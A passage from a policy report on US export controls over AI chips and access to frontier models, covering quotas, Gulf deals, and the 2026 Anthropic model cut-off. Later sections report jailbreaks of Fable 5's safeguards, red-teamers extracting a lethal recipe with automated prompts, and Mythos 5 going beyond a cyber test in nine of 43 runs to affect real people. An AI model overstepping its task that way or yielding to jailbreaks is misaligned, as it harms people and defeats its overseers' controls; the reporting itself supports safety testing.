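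Approval required a company to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year and meet the US government's high-security standard for cloud services. Server rooms could not have windows. Applicants from the middle tier also had to provide a list of customers and show they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

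The framework also controlled model weights for the first time. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS would presume denial for users headquartered outside the top tier. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models were also exempt if they took less computing to train than a model as capable as the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. The control also applied to foreign developers. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed an American licence, or an exemption, to send the weights abroad.

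### Allied objections and the end of the quotas

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal, Greece, Czechia and the Baltic states, all members of NATO, had the same cap as countries that have no alliance with the United States. Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and India also had this cap. The top-tier exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the data centre was, so a Polish company could not have used it for a data centre in Germany.

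The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that every member state should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers also complained, as did Nvidia and other American companies that expected to lose sales.

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments had protested, but it is hard to tell how much the allies influenced the decision, because the new administration had its own reasons to discard its predecessor's policy and sell more chips.

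BIS did not formally repeal most of the framework until November 2026. For eighteen months, it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal ended the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

### The Gulf agreements

After dropping the quotas, the administration negotiated with countries one at a time, and the largest agreements were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither government has published the full text of its agreement. The known terms come from official summaries, company statements and press reports, and some are firmer than others.

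| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned volume | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years for the state-backed company Humain |
| Licensed to the national company in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
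| Security | Protections against diversion; security and reporting conditions on G42's licence | Security and reporting conditions on Humain's licence |
| Investment in the United States | Data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | A general pledge of almost $1 trillion |
| China | G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese holdings | Humain has said it will not buy from Huawei |

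**Volumes.** Reuters reported in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, that a preliminary agreement would send the UAE 500,000 chips a year. Four-fifths would go to American companies operating there and the rest to G42. At the B200's rating, G42's share would come to about 10.8 billion TPP over three years, twice what the discarded 2025 rule would have allowed a single approved company in one country. The licence G42 received six months later covered only 1.3 to 2.1 billion TPP, depending on the precision used to rate the chip. The 2025 rule would have let an approved company hold 1.58 billion by the end of that year. The UAE's advantage over that rule therefore depends mostly on what Washington has promised for later years.

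**Security.** The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. The Commerce Department attached what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements to both national companies' licences but did not publish them. The requirements may well resemble the 2025 conditions, since both address the same worry, but another government preparing a bid cannot check.

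**Investment.** The UAE must invest in, build or finance as much computing capacity in the United States as it gains at home. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had issued the first licences after the UAE made firm plans for such investment, and that they covered American companies' projects but not G42's. Saudi Arabia made a broader pledge, raising its planned investment across the US economy from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. Pledges of that size are hard to enforce and probably include spending that would have happened anyway.

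**China.** G42 had begun cutting its Chinese ties before these agreements, as a condition of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. The limits seem to apply to AI hardware and who may use it rather than to trade in general, since both countries still sell China large amounts of oil. But they weaken the Gulf states' position in future negotiations, because a buyer that has given up Huawei has a worse alternative the next time it needs a licence.

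### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements mainly concern chips and buildings. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which set up a programme to sell other countries the whole American supply chain at once. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, each of which must include:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
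- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- measures to secure the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming

Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to and state who will build, own and operate the data centres. If officials choose a package, the government can support it with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and diplomatic help. Cheap finance could matter more to a country like Kenya than a higher limit on chips, because Kenya could not have afforded 50,000 chips anyway.

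The order puts its requirements on sellers, but in practice the buyer takes on several of them. A package must comply with American export controls and policies on end users, so the buyer has to accept limits on resale and on who may use the machines. The buyer also gets its chips, cloud and models from suppliers under one government's jurisdiction. A health ministry that later wanted to replace the model would have to check whether the applications, security tools and loan terms allowed it. Whether a package locks the buyer in depends largely on those contract details, and the order does not address a buyer's right to switch.

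A group chosen under the order must still obtain any export licence its package needs, so a government could agree a loan and a price and then have to wait for the chips. Japan and South Korea endorsed exports of full-stack AI in technology agreements signed with Washington in October 2025. Those agreements state an intent to cooperate and contain no quantities or delivery dates.

### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

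Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which they could not have shipped the chips.

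The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap by controlling the hardware, while leaving the old position on cloud services partly in place. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, enough for a modest commercial service but far too little to train a frontier model.

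Morrison Foerster's account of the details shows how much work this creates for an operator in a third country:

- It must know who its customers are and who owns them, because the test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
- It must add up the computing power it provides to all such customers across sites that it has linked to work as one, so it can't stay under the limit by splitting a contract between two buildings.
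- It must get permission before changing the use of chips it already has, even if it was not a party to the original sale.
- If it was already providing more than the limit when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The last condition is hardest on data centres that took Chinese customers in good faith under the earlier opinions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. An operator could dispute those claims, but it would be challenging the agency that decides whether it gets its next shipment. Some operators will presumably drop their Chinese customers, which would affect Chinese developers' plans to release new models.

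A second part of the rule applies to chip buyers whether or not they have Chinese customers. BIS now requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It has also restored the older licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states. For other countries, such as Poland, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. In the five named countries, buyers with an American parent company are exempt, although the exporter has to report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes some sense as a precaution against diversion, since Washington can punish an American parent more easily. But it also gives American companies an advantage in five markets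 where governments have been trying to develop their own companies.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen that happen before. A foreign ministry that relied on its contacts at the Commerce Department would not have been talking to the people who wrote the rule.

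### Chip controls in the US defence bill

Congress is close to adding controls that a president could not withdraw as easily as a BIS rule. In July 2026, lawmakers moved three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last senator whose approval the measures needed gave it on 3 December. By 8 December the House text contained all three (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*), and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

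The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Two other bills have more direct consequences for middle powers. The Chip Security Act concerns tracking chips to make sure they stay where the buyer said they would be, so a hospital network in Brazil could end up with servers that report their location. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, leaving both countries less free to decide how to use their strength in that equipment.

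### Quotas and deals from the recipient's side

Under American law, BIS's rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", as the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes. The quotas did well by this standard on paper. Poland's government, for example, could look up its limit for the next three years, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a table for tracking how much of each country's allowance BIS had licensed. But BIS had not set limits beyond 2027, and the quotas were withdrawn after a change of president, before companies had to comply with them. Governments therefore could not rely on the published limits for planning.

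The Gulf agreements have so far lasted longer than the quotas did, but their chip volumes depend on licences that Washington issues in stages. Once the UAE has paid for power stations and data halls, it faces the hold-up problem, because Washington can add conditions to each new licence. The matching investments give the UAE some protection, since American projects would lose Emirati money if relations broke down, but probably not enough to balance the two sides.

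Quotas were not adjusted for population, so Malta, with about half a million people, had the same cap as India, with 1.4 billion. The tiers also divided European Union members. But a Kenyan official could see that Saudi Arabia faced the same basic limit as Kenya and had the same published route to a higher one. Under private deals, access depends on what a country can offer, and few have the Gulf's combination of capital, cheap energy and political attention. Chinese buyers have had more written guidance than many partners. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the published conditions for sales of the H200, an older chip, including a ceiling of half the computing power shipped to American customers.

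Private deals leave more room to bargain. Under the quotas, a middle-tier government could double its cap by giving assurances, or help its companies win approval, but it could not escape the cap by offering investment or electricity. The UAE made roughly that trade in a private deal. But no published limit stops the United States from asking for more in such deals, so a country with poor alternatives and little that Washington wants would probably have been better off with the quotas, even at 50,000 chips.

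The November rule uses published categories again, but without the allowances that the quotas gave. It names five countries and took effect on the day it was published, before their governments or companies could file comments. They can comment until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers.

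## How access to frontier models is granted and withdrawn

A supplier can change access to a hosted model faster than access to chips, because nobody has to ship or seize hardware. In 2026, access to the strongest American models depended on developers' own policies, informal requests from US officials, and binding government orders. Foreign users encountered all three between April and June, and had different means of contesting each.

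### Access by invitation

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It first gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, all of which build or maintain important software, so that defenders could repair flaws before such abilities spread more widely. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

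The US government was informally involved from early on. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic that spring that it opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, because of concerns about security and computing capacity. On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion anyway, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. It is not clear whether officials changed their minds or Anthropic changed its list.

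Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. This is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours large utilities and makers of widely used software. Estonia's tax authority would struggle to qualify, although it would benefit indirectly if its software suppliers were members.

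### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of cyber capability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
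2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have the model to themselves. A foreign customer who isn't a trusted partner may have to wait through both the 30 days and the period of exclusive access that follows.

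The order does not mention allies. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that should get help with cyber defence, and the agencies that would help them are American. The order creates no enforceable rights against the US government, so a foreign company could not use it to demand a place on the list or an explanation for being left off.

Under one clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The clause does not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

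### The cut-off of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, was available to anyone. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models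 stayed available, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the wording. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French power company could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

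The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, so foreign customers' access now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps its promises to the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists commitments to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing.

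The promise to report malicious activity also matters to foreign users. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A foreign ministry that uses the model for security work should probably assume that American officials could learn of requests that look suspicious.

Foreign Glasswing partners did not immediately get access to Mythos 5 when the export controls were lifted. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. A European utility, for example, still had to wait for the outcome of talks in which it had no part.

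### A private letter about a running service

Export controls mostly work through published lists, but the Commerce Department can also use an *"is informed" letter* to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a transaction the published rules may not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before writing a public rule.

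The letters are quick because they can bypass much of the usual process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. An ally that raised concerns with the State Department would have been talking to officials who did not need to approve the letter.

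The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. An expert consulted by Reuters says in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the department had never used its power to impose interim controls before.

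It was unclear what the department was controlling. American export law covers "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not name that item. The Biden administration's abandoned quota framework had controlled model weights, but in June the department treated the model itself as the controlled technology.

The department also treated use of the model as an export, although the weights stay in the data centre and only the model's answers leave it. This conflicted with BIS's earlier opinions on remote access, which covered software as well as computing power. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not already have that power. BIS has not applied the letter's reasoning consistently since then. Its November rule on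 rented chips left the earlier opinions partly in place.

The letter's geographical reach was also new. The rule on military intelligence covers only particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner.

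The restriction could also affect people without an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools and software agents that passed requests to the models in the background. If an American company's sales software did this, a colleague using it in Toronto might have been receiving a controlled export.

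No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore use the same argument again, and any company that receives a similar letter will have no ruling to rely on.

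### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. OpenAI complied without being ordered to. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick also wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

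OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others.

The preview restricted all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, although only one was the flagship. OpenAI described another, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 and half the price. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Foreign businesses therefore had to wait for a cheaper model for ordinary work as well as for the most powerful one. OpenAI did not explain whether officials had asked it to restrict all three models or whether it preferred to launch them together.

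By 8 July the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The delay was short and applied to most Americans as well as to foreigners, so it is weak evidence that Washington wants to keep frontier AI within the United States. But it showed that officials could delay a product's worldwide release without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

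In July, CNBC reported that the US government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* links this requirement to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for information about software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said the programme would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government gave "approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary.

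CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, but the events of June make their account plausible. Lutnick's second letter contained a list of approved organisations, and OpenAI's preview was open only to companies that the government had accepted. Participation may be voluntary in that no law requires a developer to submit its list, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

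The White House did not publish the finished framework, but officials briefed a small group of companies on it on 4 August, and people at the meetings described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the government's review of up to 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which should reduce the chance that the public version differs much from the tested one.

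Foreign governments could not find out whether they qualified as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment for Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and the United Kingdom did not respond. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller American developers had a similar complaint, and were concerned that a few dominant companies were shaping rules that could entrench closed models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unresolved whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer directly affects whether bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test American models before release.

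The government may have good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. A detailed description of the cyber tests could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, or show an attacker which abilities officials fear most. But the government could publish the procedure for becoming a trusted partner, and say whether foreign organisations are eligible, without revealing any test.

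The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gives recipients some assurance about models they can already download, but the exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same round of briefings that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Even if they did, a voluntary American process would do little to delay a Chinese developer.

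### The security case for acting quickly

Anthropic's own description of its models supports much of the government's case. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is the same model underneath, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. Anthropic also doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are requests phrased so that a model's safeguards fail.

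Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and cloud suppliers, then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, gave the government's account the day after the letter (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

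Officials may also have worried about who was using the models. Unauthorised users had gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April. The news site Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had also gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the Fable jailbreak.

The strongest argument for the cut-off is that the government could restore the service within days if the bypass turned out to be minor, but if it was serious, nobody could undo a hostile agency's discovery of flaws. Officials did not yet know how serious the bypass was, and writing a public rule would have taken months. A worldwide restriction was also harder to evade than one limited to China and Russia, since a user in either country could open an account through a company elsewhere.

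This argument supports a short emergency stop better than it supports the terms on which access returned. By 26 June the government had enough confidence in the safeguards to let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. Fable 5, the more heavily protected version, remained unavailable for another five days. The delay may have been due to work on a new safeguard, or to the much larger number of people who would use Fable 5, but the government published no explanation.

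### Objections to the cut-off and to routine approval

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. When it repeated the Amazon tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could use one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same help from other models. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it by running the same requests.

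The government has published less evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. Without seeing the evaluation, a foreign government can't judge how likely another cut-off is.

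About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration in an open letter to lift the restrictions (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. On this view, the cut-off took a tool away from defenders and did little to slow attackers. The argument is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

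Critics also wondered whether the administration had singled out Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had then put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were concerned about the models' capabilities and not just about one company. But OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got an order afterwards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before release, so cooperating in advance had evidently not protected the company.

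Sacks supported the June order, but in July he warned against holding American AI back. He was responding to the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. He wrote that "the rest of the world won’t play by our rules" if the United States bogged itself down. The two positions are compatible because an emergency stop for a suspected fault is different from a lasting slowdown of the whole industry. His July argument is more useful to recipient countries because it gives Washington a self-interested reason to keep selling.

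The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that officials now set the standards, choose the early users and decide the release date without published rules or authority from Congress. It proposes a law allowing temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Disclosure would help foreign governments plan, but court review would help them less unless American companies brought cases on points that also mattered to customers abroad.

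### What recipient countries lost and how they responded

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few hospitals or factories could have come to depend on its particular abilities. Some customers had probably adopted it without deciding to, because their software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. They could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, but had to reroute their systems and check that the older model did the job. The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

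Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying, companies were testing and hospitals were piloting. These uses were at an early stage, so losing them probably did little immediate harm. If the same order had covered Anthropic's older models, which customers had been building into their work for months, the loss would have been much harder to cope with.

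The cut-off became a diplomatic problem because G7 leaders were meeting at Evian in France the following week. Euronews (2026) reported that they arrived with a "bad aftertaste". President Emmanuel Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned off access like a light switch, according to Newsday (2026).

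Macron's warning was a bargaining argument of the kind Hirschman would have recognised. Foreign customers pay less for a service they might lose, which reduces what investors will pay for the company. Anthropic was vulnerable to this pressure because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after being valued at more than $900 billion. The pressure works less well on the Commerce Department. Lutnick attributed the reversal to Anthropic's commitments, and American organisations regained access first. Allied complaints may have helped in private, but there is little public evidence that they decided the outcome.

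At the summit Macron tried to get Europe onto the American list. He led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying advanced models through trusted partners, and discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). This was practical, because a list of approved organisations already seemed more likely than a return to open sale. But even if Europe got onto the list, Washington could still remove it.

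Others in France wanted less dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate and former interior minister, said the cut-off was a wake-up call. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal, and proposed greater European autonomy. Singapore's government told its parliament that the country could not assume it would get early access to frontier models.

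The cut-off gave supporters of European and Canadian sovereignty plans a vivid example, but it did not cause those plans, which were already under way. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, covering chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. The week before the G7 met, Canada had published a national AI strategy that strongly emphasised sovereignty.

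### Foreign access after the summer

By the autumn Anthropic was selling two versions of its best models. Fable versions are for broad use and have safeguards that limit them in risky areas. Mythos versions go to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme through which security teams can apply for access and another for life sciences researchers. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some other Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

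An application process is better for foreign organisations than an invitation-only programme, because they can at least ask to join. But Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 does not list eligible countries or explain whether the US government can reject an applicant. A bank in São Paulo therefore cannot tell from the page whether it has the same chance as a bank in Texas, or who would have made the decision if it were rejected.

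More is publicly known about the summer's general releases than about the autumn's. Fable 5 returned to American and foreign users on the same day in July. Access differed most clearly by nationality for Mythos 5, which approved American organisations got first. If that pattern has continued, ordinary businesses in a recipient country face short and unpredictable delays, while its cyber defenders may wait longer than their American counterparts for the tools they most need.

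### Notice, reasons and appeal

A foreign user who loses access needs to know who made the decision, because that determines whom to ask and whether there is any remedy.

| | Company policy | Informal government request | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Project Glasswing | GPT-5.6 preview | Letter of 12 June |
| Who decides | The developer | The developer, under pressure from officials | The Commerce Department |
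| Notice to foreign users | Whatever the contract or published terms promise | None required | None; access ended the same evening |
| Reasons | General criteria, if the developer publishes them | The developer's summary of what officials want | Legal grounds in a private letter |
| Possible remedy | Apply again, or use another supplier | Lobby the developer or Washington | Wait for a licence or a reversal; a lawsuit is possible but untested |

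**Company policy** is the easiest of the three to influence. A developer wants customers and can change its criteria if a foreign government offers better security or a large contract. It can also refuse access without fully explaining why. A customer may have a claim if the developer cuts off a service it contracted to supply, but an organisation that was never admitted to a restricted programme has no such claim.

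**An informal request** is probably the hardest to challenge, even though it has no legal force. The developer can say it was following the government's wishes, while the government can say the developer acted voluntarily. A court may have no document to examine. A foreign government's best chance is to learn of the request early, which depends on having contacts in the right White House offices and at the company.

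**A binding order** does the most damage in the shortest time, but it is a written document that lawyers can contest. Foreign users are still in a weak position. The June letter told Anthropic to apply for licences, so a hospital in Manchester would have had to persuade Anthropic to apply for one. Legion's lawsuit shows that a customer can sue, but Legion was an American company, and its case ended before a judge decided whether the government had exceeded its powers.

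The three can also overlap. At the end of June, foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. The binding order had ended and Anthropic said it wanted to extend access, but the company was still coordinating with officials. A partner could not easily tell whether it would get the model by improving its security plan, calling the White House or waiting longer.

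## Testing, warnings and rules in countries without frontier developers

A recipient government needs information about frontier models as well as access to them. A model that finds software flaws can endanger a country's hospitals and banks even if the developer doesn't sell it there. Governments can learn what such a model does by testing it, with the developer's agreement, or by passing a law that requires the developer to report on it. Britain has relied mostly on testing and the European Union on law.

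### Why governments test models before release

Testing a model before release gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards and the government time to warn the organisations most at risk. A later test can still find a danger, but by then criminals and foreign intelligence agencies may have the model too. Testing before release also lets officials check the claims of a company that wants to sell the model.

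Government testers usually need more than an ordinary customer account. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others, so a customer sees only part of what a model can do. Testers want to see the rest because someone may later get past the safeguards or steal the weights. They also attack the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at Britain's AI Security Institute that bombarded one model with thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

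In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. A government that wants to test frontier models therefore needs the skill to contain them.

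Results like these can change a developer's view of its models. By the time Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those tests presumably included the Institute's.

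### How Britain came to test American models

Rishi Sunak's government set up the Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no British law required them to. The Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it can't block a release or fine a company for refusing to take part. Companies still had reasons to agree, because they got expert testing at British taxpayers' expense and could tell customers that a government had examined their models.

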